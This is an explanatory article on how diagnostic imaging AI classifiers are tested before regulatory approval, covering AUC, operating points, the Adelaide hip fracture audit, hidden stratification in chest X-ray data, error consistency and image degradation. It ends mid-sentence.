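# Testing diagnostic imaging AI before approval for rare, implausible errors

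## Diagnostic image classifiers and how they are tested before sale

A diagnostic image classifier is software that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for the presence of a disease or finding. Hospitals mostly buy classifiers to help clinicians see urgent scans sooner or find disease they might otherwise miss. According to estimates in Knowable Magazine, the average human error rate in reading diagnostic images is 3 to 5%, or about 40 million errors worldwide each year.

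Manufacturers usually have to show a regulator or an independent assessor evidence that a classifier is accurate before they can sell it. Most of that evidence consists of averages over a set of test images, and the meaning of those averages depends on what the software computes.

### From image to score to result

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process these numbers in a long series of simple steps. Each step multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the result to the next step. Developers set the weights by training the network on thousands of images already labelled diseased or healthy. They compare the network's output with the label and adjust the weights slightly to bring the two closer, repeating this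 many times. They don't specify what a fracture looks like, so the finished network relies on whatever patterns in the pixels happened to separate the two labels in the training images, and it is usually hard to find out what those patterns were.

The network outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1. Developers sometimes adjust the scores so that 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance of disease. Without that adjustment, the score only ranks images, with higher scores for images more like the diseased training cases. The network will score any grid of numbers of the right size, so a badly blurred scan gets a score just as a sharp one does, unless the developers have added a separate check on image quality.

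Someone has to choose an operating point, the score above which the classifier reports the finding as present. The choice is a trade-off. For example, suppose a manufacturer runs a classifier on 1,000 images, of which 100 show the disease and 900 don't.

| Score | Diseased images | Healthy images | Sensitivity if the operating point is the bottom of this band | Specificity at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
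| Above 0.8 | 70 | 9 | 70% | 99% |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 20 | 36 | 90% | 95% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.5 | 8 | 135 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.2 or below | 2 | 720 | 100% | 0% |

At an operating point of 0.5, the classifier calls 90 of the 100 diseased images positive (70 + 20), so its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases called positive, is 90%. It also calls 45 healthy images positive (9 + 36) and the other 855 negative, so its specificity, the share of healthy cases called negative, is 855/900, or 95%. Lowering the operating point to 0.2 catches eight more diseased cases but adds 135 false alarms. Raising it to 0.8 removes most of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses 30 diseased cases instead of ten.

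The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. Each operating point is a dot on the curve, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal. The area under the curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. It can be calculated from the table by pairing every diseased image with every healthy one, which makes 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. A pair counts as a win if the diseased image is in a higher band, and as half a win if both images are in the same band. Each of the 70 diseased images in the top band has 891 wins against the healthy images in lower bands and nine half-wins against those in its own, for a total of 895.5. Adding up the wins for all the diseased images gives 87,165, so the AUC is 87,165/90,000, or about 0.97. Random scores would give 0.5, and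 perfect separation would give 1.

AUC covers every possible operating point, so it is useful for comparing classifiers whose makers chose different ones. A hospital, though, runs the software at one operating point, and its staff notice how many of the alarms are real. That share depends heavily on how common the disease is. In the table, 90 of 135 alarms are correct. If only 1% of 10,000 patients had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the classifier would still find 90 of the 100 diseased patients but would also raise 495 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct. Most diseases are uncommon in the population that a clinic scans for them, so clinicians who use a good classifier may still spend much of their time overruling it.

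### The usual evidence

The cheapest test uses a retrospective test set, which consists of images that hospitals took in the past for ordinary care and that were not used in training. Each image needs a reference standard, meaning the best available answer to whether the disease was present. This can come from a biopsy, a later scan, or the consensus of several specialists who read the image without knowing the classifier's output. The developers then run the classifier by itself on the whole set (a standalone test) and compute sensitivity, specificity and AUC against the reference standard.

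Such a test can cover thousands of images quickly, but the figures depend a lot on who assembled the set and how. If the disease affects one patient in a hundred, 1,000 consecutive images will contain only about ten diseased cases, so developers often add more, as in the table above. They may also drop scans they consider unreadable, and the accuracy figure then covers only readable scans. If the reference standard is a panel's opinion, a classifier's correct answer counts as an error when the panel is wrong.

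In one type of reader study, clinicians read the same images as the classifier, and the investigators compare the results. In another, each clinician reads the images with and without the software's output, usually several weeks apart so that memory of the first reading fades, and the investigators measure how much the software changed the clinicians' accuracy. Clinicians differ a lot from one another, so a result from a single radiologist may not hold for others. Health authorities therefore often expect a "fully crossed multi-reader, multi-case" study, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation of radiological devices. In such a study, every reader reads every case under every condition. This is the right design for separating the software's effect from the readers' habits, but it takes a lot of specialists' time, so reader studies tend to use far fewer images than standalone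 tests.

External validation tests a classifier on images from a hospital that contributed nothing to its training. Hospitals differ in their scanners, exposure settings and patients, and a network can come to rely on local details unrelated to disease. For instance, if one hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular portable X-ray machine, the look of that machine's images predicts disease there but not elsewhere. A test set from the same hospital can't expose this problem because it contains the same pattern. Images from a second hospital may well expose it as a drop in accuracy, but they can only reveal reliance on details that differ between the two hospitals.

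### What the software is for

The harm a wrong score does depends on what happens after it. US federal rules, published online in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), classify this software largely on that basis.

Some products flag places on an image that may be abnormal, but a clinician still reads the whole image. For example, according to the clearance record that the consultancy Innolitics has copied to its site, Overjet's Periapical Radiolucency Assist helps dentists find dark areas around the roots of teeth on X-rays, which can be a sign of infection. If the software misses one, the dentist may still find it independently. A false mark leads to a second look or, occasionally, unnecessary treatment.

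Triage software only changes the order in which clinicians read cases. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage (Innolitics also holds its record) checks adult chest X-rays for signs of fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung, so that clinicians can read those cases first. It does not highlight any part of the image. US rules do not allow such software to remove a case from the queue, so if it misses a collapsed lung, a clinician still reads the X-ray in its ordinary turn, but the delay can be serious.

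Errors in software that assists diagnosis can directly affect the clinician's judgement. *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, a rule in the eCFR, covers products that characterise a lesion as more or less suspicious and leave the decision to the clinician. Newer products both find and characterise lesions. A low score on a real cancer could lead a clinician not to order a biopsy, and clinicians who have learned to trust the software are most at risk of this mistake.

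A few products make the diagnostic decision without a clinician. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, examines retinal photographs of people with diabetes for eye disease, and it can return a result in a general practice where no eye specialist looks at the picture. If it misses the disease, the patient may go home untreated until the next screening, whereas a false alarm leads to a specialist, who can correct it. *From X-Rays to AI* notes that most of the detection and diagnosis software authorised by the US regulator supports a clinician's decision, so in principle the clinician can catch a wrong score before it affects the patient.

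### Routes to market and the number of products

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US regulator. A manufacturer submits a 510(k) to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, or "substantially equivalent" to it (FDA, *Premarket Notification 510(k)*). A De Novo request is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no such predecessor (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request*). Once the FDA grants the request, later products can claim equivalence to that device. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* calls the agency's most rigorous route.

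In the European Union, the manufacturer places a CE mark on a device after it passes a conformity assessment, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Medical devices*. For the higher risk classes, an independent "notified body" must take part in that assessment, under rules that the Council of the EU summarises.

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations on it from September 1995 to December 2025. The FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of them, or 76.5%. Authorisations averaged 1.8 a year up to 2014 and reached 331 in 2025. Of the 1,430 authorisations, 1,376 were 510(k) clearances, 37 were De Novo grants and 17 were premarket approvals.

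Golshani founded GigHz, whose business includes clinical AI software, according to a company press release (GigHz, 2026), but others have reproduced the count. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) downloaded the list separately and found the same total and the same number of 510(k) clearances. They counted 576 manufacturers, while Golshani and Joseph counted 740, probably because the latter treated every company name as a separate company. The list changes over time, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gave a figure of about 1,450 in June 2026.

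The total of 1,094 is larger than the number of diagnostic classifiers in the strict sense. An updated product that needs a new clearance appears as a new entry, and the radiology entries include software that does other jobs, such as outlining organs. The list doesn't record what each device is for, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Not every product on the list comes with the full set of tests. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes an analysis of 903 products in *JAMA Network Open*, which found clinical performance studies for only 505 of them (55.9%) at the time of clearance. Prospective trials, which enrol patients and follow them forward, are much rarer. An MIT team searched for them across 1,357 authorised devices and could link 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely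 have patient outcome data* gives the source of this work as *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026. Of the 1,059 radiology devices in the search, three had such a trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. A search of this kind misses unregistered trials and excludes retrospective reader studies, so the remaining products may still have been tested, but the case for most products rests on old images.

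All of these tests, whether on old images or new ones, report averages, which count every error equally. In the table above, the classifier misses ten of the 100 diseased images at an operating point of 0.5. Its sensitivity is 90% whether all ten are faint shadows that many radiologists would also miss or one of them is a hip fracture that any doctor would see. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, told Knowable Magazine that even software more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that humans would not. He imagined a tool that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans, where radiologists find 90%, and pointed out that the radiologist would still find some of the 5% that the tool missed. So a product can beat clinicians on AUC, improve their accuracy in a reader study and perform well on another hospital's images, and still give a few patients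 an answer that no competent clinician would have given.

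## What average accuracy measures and what it hides

A classifier can be much more accurate for some patients than for others, because patients differ in age, anatomy, type of disease and the machine used to image them. Average accuracy combines the results for all patients into one number, so a failure confined to a small group barely changes it.

### Overall error as a weighted sum

A subgroup is a set of cases that share a feature, such as a disease variant, a scanner or an age band. If each test image belongs to exactly one subgroup, the overall error rate is

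E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

where w is a subgroup's share of the test images and e is the error rate within it. The shares add up to 1. A subgroup with 1% of the images can therefore add at most one percentage point to the overall error, even if the classifier gets every image in it wrong. Sensitivity follows the same formula with only the diseased cases counted, and specificity follows it with only the healthy ones.

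Average accuracy weights each kind of case by its share of the test set, which may be very different from its share in the clinic. Any kind of case the developers left out has a share of zero, so it can't affect the result.

### The Adelaide hip fracture study

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) gives enough detail about one classifier to fill in the formula. The classifier detects hip fractures (breaks at the upper end of the thigh bone) on X-rays of the pelvis. The researchers trained it on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of them fractured, and tested it on 4,577 hips from other patients, all from the emergency department. They identified the fractures in the test set from X-ray reports, later scans and at least six months of surgical records. Surgeons had operated on 91%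 of these fractures, which makes the reference standard unusually reliable.

The main comparison was a reader study on 400 of the test hips, half of them fractured. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the images on diagnostic-quality monitors. The classifier's AUC was 0.994 and theirs was 0.969. At its operating point, a score of 0.62, the classifier had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, and none of the doctors in the study matched it on either measure.

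The scoring rules account for part of that lead. Readers chose between four answers, and only "definitely fracture" counted as positive. A radiologist who answered "likely fracture, needs further imaging" therefore got no credit for a real fracture, though in practice that patient would have had another scan. Counting such answers as positive raised the radiologists' AUC to 0.985 and reduced the classifier's lead from 0.025 to 0.009.

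The classifier made ten errors on the 400 hips. The paper's text lists them as "nine false negatives and one false negative", but a specificity of 99.5% on 200 hips without fractures means that the last was a false positive. The team then carried out an algorithmic audit, a planned search for a system's failures, in which a radiologist reviewed every error. Hips with abnormal bones or joints seemed too common among the errors, so the team checked all 400 images and found six such hips, with either a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the joint) or Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal texture of bone. The classifier had got three of the six wrong. The paper's other counts imply that two of these were missed fractures and the third was the study's only false positive.

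| Subgroup | Images | Share of images | Errors | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bones or joints | 6 | 1.5% | 3 | 50% | 0.75 points |
| All other hips | 394 | 98.5% | 7 | 1.8% | 1.75 points |
| Total | 400 | 100% | 10 | 2.5% | 2.5 points |

Without the six abnormal hips, the overall error would have been 1.8% instead of 2.5%. If the classifier had got all six wrong, the overall error would have been 3.25%, which would still look excellent. An average can even improve while a subgroup gets worse. If a software update got all six abnormal hips wrong but corrected four of the other seven errors, it would make nine errors in total, and the overall error would fall to 2.25%.

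The overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases. On the full set of 4,577 hips, where only 14% were fractured, sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity 99.1%. That means about 35 missed fractures and 35 false alarms, or an overall error of 1.5%. Sensitivity and specificity were both slightly worse than in the reader study, but the overall error was lower because healthy hips are easier for this classifier and there were more of them. Neither average covers hips with metal implants, which the researchers excluded from the start and which made up 27% of the single-hip images from the hospital. The software can detect such hips and set them aside, so excluding them is reasonable, but a buyer would need to know about it.

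One of the remaining errors surprised the authors, who called it "inhuman" because the classifier had missed a significantly displaced fracture, in which the broken pieces had clearly moved apart. They examined the error with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the score. On many images, the maps highlighted the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, which forms part of a smooth curve called Shenton's line. Radiologists check this curve too, because a fracture often breaks it. The maps hardly ever highlighted the outer edge of the bone, even where it was plainly broken. In the missed case, the displaced pieces happened to line up so that they resembled an intact curve, which may be why the classifier missed the fracture. The authors warn that saliency maps have known failings and that little can be concluded from a single error.

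### Whether six cases prove anything

Three errors in six images is weak evidence, and the true error rate in hips like these could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The radiologist also found the subgroup by looking at the errors first and then asking what they had in common. Ten errors will often have something in common by chance, and a subgroup chosen because it contains errors will tend to look worse than it is.

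Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that readers may reasonably doubt the statistical reliability of these findings, but they consider such doubts "orthogonal" to the purpose of an audit. An audit is meant to discover where a system might fail, not to estimate how often it does.

This seems right, as long as nobody quotes the 50% as the error rate for Paget's disease. Three errors are a good reason to collect more X-rays of abnormal hips and test the classifier on them before anyone relies on it. The overall error of 2.5% would not have prompted anyone to do that. The displaced fracture needs less statistical support, because one case is enough to show that the classifier can miss a fracture of that kind, though we can't tell from 400 images how often it does.

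### What the AUC leaves out

The team tested the classifier on images from another hospital, in addition to the reader study and the audit, and the result illustrates how little the AUC can reveal about a classifier in use. The AUC depends only on the order in which the scores rank the images. If a programmer divided every score by ten, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but no score would reach the operating point of 0.62, so the classifier would never report a fracture.

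The team also tested the Adelaide classifier on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them fractured. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result. But at the operating point of 0.62, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The classifier missed ten of the 40 fractures, when at its Adelaide rate it would have missed about two. Forty fractures is a small sample, but chance alone would very rarely produce a fall that large. Specificity was 100%, so the classifier had apparently given the Stanford hips lower scores overall. The team judged that the drop in sensitivity would make the system clinically unusable at Stanford.

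They could recover most of the loss, but only by lowering the operating point to 0.0001, which gave a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 87.8%. A hospital could make the same kind of adjustment if it had enough local images with confirmed diagnoses and somebody realised it was needed. A manufacturer that reported only the AUC from its external validation would have given the hospital no reason to suspect a problem.

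*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021), a thesis that includes a draft of the hip study, reports that the team used the development images to set an operating point that matched the highest sensitivity of any human reader. This was a sensible procedure, but it did not prevent the shift at Stanford, which the draft does not explain. The draft says that a model that keeps its AUC should "at face value" also keep a fairly stable sensitivity and specificity. This is not mathematically necessary, because the AUC stays the same when all the scores fall together, but that does not explain why they fell.

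The severity of an error makes no difference to the AUC either. With 200 fractures and 200 healthy hips, the reader study's AUC is based on 40,000 pairs of one fracture and one healthy hip. A fracture that scored below every healthy hip would be ranked wrongly in 200 of them, lowering the AUC by 0.005. The drop is the same whether the fracture is a hairline crack or a bone in two pieces. In the study's subgroup results, the classifier's AUC was 1.000 to three decimal places on both moderately and severely displaced fractures, compared with 0.990 and 0.946 respectively for the radiologists. The missed displaced fracture presumably belonged to one of these groups. If so, it scored below 0.62 but above nearly all the healthy hips, so it barely lowered the AUC, even though a patient with that fracture would have received a negative result.

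These figures also leave out the model's confidence. At an operating point of 0.62, a fracture scored 0.60 and one scored 0.01 are both misses, and sensitivity counts them equally. But a clinician who can see the scores may be more likely to take a second look at the image scored 0.60. The very low operating point that the Stanford images required suggests that some real fractures there had scores close to zero. Software that reads tissue slides has the same problem. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that a model can have a high AUC across all patients and still confidently misclassify unusual areas within a tumour or tissue altered by treatment.

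### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Before looking at individual errors, the Adelaide team had compared the classifier's results by age, sex and type of fracture, but not by bone disease, and found nothing clearly wrong. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) had already named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a dataset contains unrecognised subgroups that may affect how well a classifier performs. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some near its edge. A developer who has only that label can compute the classifier's sensitivity for lung cancer overall, but not for each subgroup.

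Their main example comes from CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels cover 14 findings, including pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and makes it collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a classifier trained on this collection and found that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present.

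| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87. (An 80:20 weighted average of the two AUCs would be 0.91, so the three figures were probably not calculated from exactly the same comparison images.) The classifier did best on patients who had already been treated and were in little danger. It did much worse on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal and a warning would be useful. A hospital that bought such software to find collapsed lungs sooner would be relying on the lower AUC for untreated patients without having seen it.

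The authors think the gap arose partly, but not necessarily entirely, because the network had learned to detect drains. In the training images, a drain was a good sign that the label would be "pneumothorax". Untreated pneumothoraces are also often small, and radiologists commonly miss them too, so some of the gap may reflect harder images. The cause matters here because missing a faint pneumothorax that many radiologists would miss is an ordinary error, whereas missing a large one because there is no drain in the image is not.

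A classifier may also do badly on a subgroup because the subgroup is rare, its labels are often wrong or its visual signs are subtle. The researchers tested the effect of rarity on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday pictures that includes dolphins as one of five kinds of marine mammal. They removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training images and trained the network again. Its accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but its accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Rarity therefore makes the classifier worse on the subgroup and also gives the subgroup too little weight in the average for the damage to show.

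The 2020 paper also includes an earlier analysis of the Adelaide classifier, on 643 fractures. Overall sensitivity was 98.1%, but it was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, on these figures, about seven of the roughly 12 misses. The differences in sensitivity were statistically significant but the differences in AUC were not, so a developer who compared subgroups by AUC alone could have missed the lower sensitivity for these fractures.

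Good training can prevent at least some of this. Seah (2021), with Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues, tested a commercial chest X-ray classifier for the same weakness in pneumothorax cases. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form in which pressure builds up in the chest. In every subgroup they examined, any shortfall in AUC relative to the whole test set was within their margin of 0.05. So a classifier trained on pneumothorax cases need not depend on drains. However, testing AUC could not rule out a drop in sensitivity at the operating point, and the test covered only subgroups the investigators had thought of.

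The hard part is thinking of the right subgroups and having the data to identify them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subgroup separately, which requires records of the scanner, the patient's background and the variant of disease. Those records are often incomplete. The Adelaide team, for example, had no information on patients' race or ethnicity. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always match the categories in the information developers have, and proposes a method for finding subgroups without it. Automatic searches of this kind go back at least to the 2020 paper, where researchers tried grouping images that the network processed in similar ways. This separated X-rays with drains from those without fairly well but failed on a set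 of bone and joint X-rays, so a search that finds nothing is weak reassurance.

Even when developers have the labels, the subgroup that matters may not be the one they expect. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined classifiers for mammograms, breast X-rays used to screen for cancer, and accounted for overlaps between subgroups. Missed abnormalities were significantly associated with architectural distortion, a sign in which the tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, often with no visible lump. They were not significantly associated with race or breast density.

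### Reader studies in 2026

Recent reader studies still lead with averages, though some include results for a subgroup or two. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI comparable to radiologists in detecting foot fractures* (2026) describes a study presented at that year's European Congress of Radiology, in which AI and radiologists both performed well overall on foot and ankle X-rays. On Lisfranc fractures, which affect the joints in the middle of the foot, the software's sensitivity was 65.4% and the radiologists' was 80.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the percentages could come from as few as 26 fractures. Like the six Adelaide hips, this result is a reason to look at more cases.

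A larger study, published in *Radiology* in September 2026, tested OccuNet, a classifier for fractures in the neck of the thigh bone. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* reports that Tian and colleagues used images from 2,576 patients at four hospitals, 810 for training and 1,766 for testing. Every patient also had a CT or MRI scan, so the reference standard did not depend on what anyone could see on the X-ray. Across the pooled test sets, sensitivity was 97.5%, specificity 98.8% and AUC 0.99. With the software's help, radiologists and emergency physicians both read faster, and their sensitivity rose from 93.7% to 97.2% and from 84.3% to 95.6%, respectively.

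OccuNet had higher sensitivity than the Adelaide classifier and slightly lower specificity, and it was tested on more than four times as many patients as the Adelaide reader study included. But its figures pool an internal test set with three external ones, so they would partly hide a drop in sensitivity at any one hospital, like the drop seen at Stanford. AuntMinnie mentions no analysis of the errors, although the journal article may contain one. OccuNet missed about one fracture in 40, and a hospital would want to know whether the missed fractures were hairline cracks or obvious breaks.

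The article gives results for one subgroup, the 189 fractures that were invisible or unclear on the original X-ray. OccuNet found 94.7% of them, compared with 86.2% for radiologists and 68.8% for emergency physicians. This may be the study's most valuable result for patients, because these are the fractures that doctors are most likely to miss. But it has little bearing on implausible errors, which are wrong outputs on images that almost all competent clinicians would read correctly. To find those errors, the investigators would have to examine the easy cases that OccuNet got wrong.

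## Errors a clinician would not make, and why poor images provoke them

An error is implausible only if almost all competent clinicians would have read the same image correctly, and sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not measure this. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) describe a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgical skin markings with melanoma, though a dermatologist knows that the ink has nothing to do with the disease. This association raised the classifier's false positive rate by 40% in an external validation.

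### Measuring implausibility

To test whether an error is implausible, investigators can show the image to several clinicians who don't know the diagnosis or the classifier's output. The error counts as implausible if nearly all of them, say nine in ten, read the image correctly. This method follows the definition closely, but it is expensive, and small panels are unreliable. If 80% of all clinicians would read an image correctly, a panel of five will be unanimously right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and a panel of ten about 11%. The Adelaide hip study had five radiologists, so even if all five read an image correctly, that would be weak evidence that the image was easy.

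Another approach measures how far the output is from the truth in clinical terms. Clinicians rank the possible mistakes by harm in advance, so nobody has to read the images again. Missing the displaced fracture, as the Adelaide classifier did, would rank near the top. But a harmful mistake is not always an obvious one. For example, good radiologists do miss small cancers behind the heart on chest X-rays, which is dangerous for the patient.

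The easiest approach is to alter the image in a way that readers ignore, such as a slight change in brightness, and see whether the result changes. This needs no reference standard, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, so if two copies of one image get opposite results, one must be wrong. A computer can run the check on thousands of images. However, it can't find an error that the classifier makes on every copy, and it will also flag trivial changes, such as a score that slips from 0.63 to 0.61 when the operating point is 0.62.

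These approaches can disagree about the same image. Suppose a slightly blurred mammogram shows a faint cancer. Six of ten radiologists find it, and they would find it equally often on a sharp copy. The classifier calls the sharp copy positive and the blurred one negative. By the panel's results, the error is ordinary, since four radiologists made it too. But the harm is serious, because a patient with cancer gets a negative result. The classifier also fails the alteration check, because its result changed with blur that made no difference to the radiologists. Or suppose the classifier misses a small pneumothorax on every copy of an X-ray. All ten radiologists can see it, but it would heal without treatment. Only the panel would identify that error as implausible.

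The panel should make the final decision on whether an error qualifies, because the definition depends on what clinicians would do. Harm rankings and alteration checks are still useful for choosing which images to show the panel, since few manufacturers could afford to have ten radiologists read every image.

### Mistakes of other kinds

A subtle miss, such as an overlooked hairline crack, is an error many clinicians would also make. A biased subgroup result is a difference in error rates between groups of patients, so no single image can show it. The errors that cause this difference may be subtle, implausible or a mixture of both, as with the classifier that relied on chest drains.

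Some apparent errors are mistakes in the reference standard. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, cite an estimate that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, are plainly wrong. Medical labels can be much more accurate, but an accurate classifier makes so few errors that even a few wrong labels can account for a large share of its apparent errors. If a classifier disagrees with the label in 2.5% of cases, and in 1% of cases the classifier is right and the label is wrong, then 40% of its apparent errors aren't errors. A panel helps here too, because its readers will usually agree with the classifier when the label is wrong.

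An adversarial image is made deliberately by an attacker who knows the network's weights or can query it many times. The attacker finds a tiny change to the pixels that reverses the network's result and is often too faint for a person to see. Any clinician would read such an image correctly, so the error fits the definition. But random noise almost never forms the pattern an attacker would choose, so a successful attack is only weak evidence of how often errors will occur in ordinary use.

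Protecting a classifier against attacks doesn't protect it against ordinary degradation. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training set. Geirhos and colleagues tested five networks with increasing amounts of it and found that more of this training made a network more vulnerable to random degradation. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Across all 17 of their test sets, average accuracy fell modestly, from 54.5% with no adversarial training to 50.1% with the most. A manufacturer that has hardened a classifier against attackers still has to test it on blurred and noisy images.

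### Error consistency

Two readers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency, the agreement of two readers' mistakes beyond chance. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare people's answers to a questionnaire. The formula is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

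where c_obs is the share of images on which both readers are right or both are wrong. The term c_exp is the share to expect if the two readers' errors had nothing to do with each other. For readers with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose a radiologist and a classifier read the same 200 images and each gets 20 wrong. Both accuracies are 0.9, so the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. By chance, they would both be right on 162 images and both wrong on two.

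| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 170 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 162 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 160 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

When κ is 0, 18 of the classifier's 20 errors are on images that the radiologist read correctly, compared with only ten when κ is 0.44. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, for two readers of equal accuracy, as the share of images on which one copies the other. We would therefore expect a κ of 0.44 if the classifier copied the radiologist on 44% of the images and answered independently on the rest.

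In the 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with standard networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ between pairs of people was 0.331, while κ between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, was 0.068. Between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain, κ was 0.711. The two networks therefore failed on much the same pictures despite their quite different designs, and those were mostly not the pictures that people found hard.

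A low κ does not prove that any particular error is implausible. It compares readers two at a time, and one radiologist may correctly read an image that half of their colleagues would misread. κ also treats all errors alike, so missing one displaced fracture barely changes it.

The accuracy of medical classifiers also limits κ, which, as Klein and colleagues point out, can't be high when two readers' accuracies differ much. If the radiologist gets 20 of the 200 images wrong and the classifier only two, κ can't exceed about 0.17, even if the radiologist also got those two wrong. Estimates of κ are also noisy. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the gap that earlier work had found between people and networks. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed that work, the general gap held up, but many of the differences between networks were not statistically significant.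 Comparing two hospital classifiers in this way would require a very large set of difficult images.

### How medical images degrade

Noise is unavoidable in X-ray imaging because photons arrive at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, so the relative noise is 1/√N. Cutting the dose to a quarter therefore doubles the relative noise, for example from 1% at 10,000 photons to 2% at 2,500. Hospitals keep doses low to protect patients, and large patients absorb more of the beam, so some noisy images are normal. The table lists this and other common forms of image degradation.

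| Degradation | What a clinician does | What a network may do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from a low dose | Looks past the grain to larger structures, and distrusts faint detail | Treat speckle as the fine texture of disease, or fail to detect disease beneath it |
| Motion of the patient | Recognises smeared or doubled edges, and asks for a repeat if they hide something | Lose thin lines such as cracks, and return a low score |
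| Defocus, in photographs of the retina or skin and in tissue slides | Refocuses or takes another picture | Score the tissue as healthy because small spots have vanished |
| Over- or underexposure | Adjusts brightness and contrast, and treats blank areas as unread | Mistake a change in brightness for a change in the tissue |
| Compression to save storage | Notices blocky patches, and opens the original file | Respond to the edges of the blocks, or to the loss of texture |
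| Poor positioning | Checks landmarks, such as whether the collarbones are symmetrical | Take the darker lung of a patient who has turned for a diseased one, or score an image that cuts off part of the lung as if it were complete |
| Phone photograph of an X-ray film | Recognises glare, shadows and tilt, and asks for the film | Treat a reflection as part of the body |

Digital X-ray systems correct brightness automatically, so an underexposed image may look normal at a glance, with graininess the only sign of the problem.

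The clinician's main advantage is knowing what caused the defect. A radiologist who sees doubled ribs concludes that the patient breathed, and reads the rest of the image accordingly. A network applies the same arithmetic to every pixel, whether it records tissue or a reflection, and cannot discount the reflection unless it happened to learn how in training. Clinicians can also say that an image is unreadable. Poor image quality still affects them, however. Makino and colleagues cite research showing that blur in mammograms becomes visible to radiologists at about 0.4 mm of movement and can make cancers harder for them to detect.

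### Radiologists and networks on blurred mammograms

To compare the effect of blur on radiologists and networks, Makino and colleagues used a mathematical filter. Any image can be treated as a sum of waves of light and dark, from very broad to very fine, and the filter multiplies the strength of each wave by

exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

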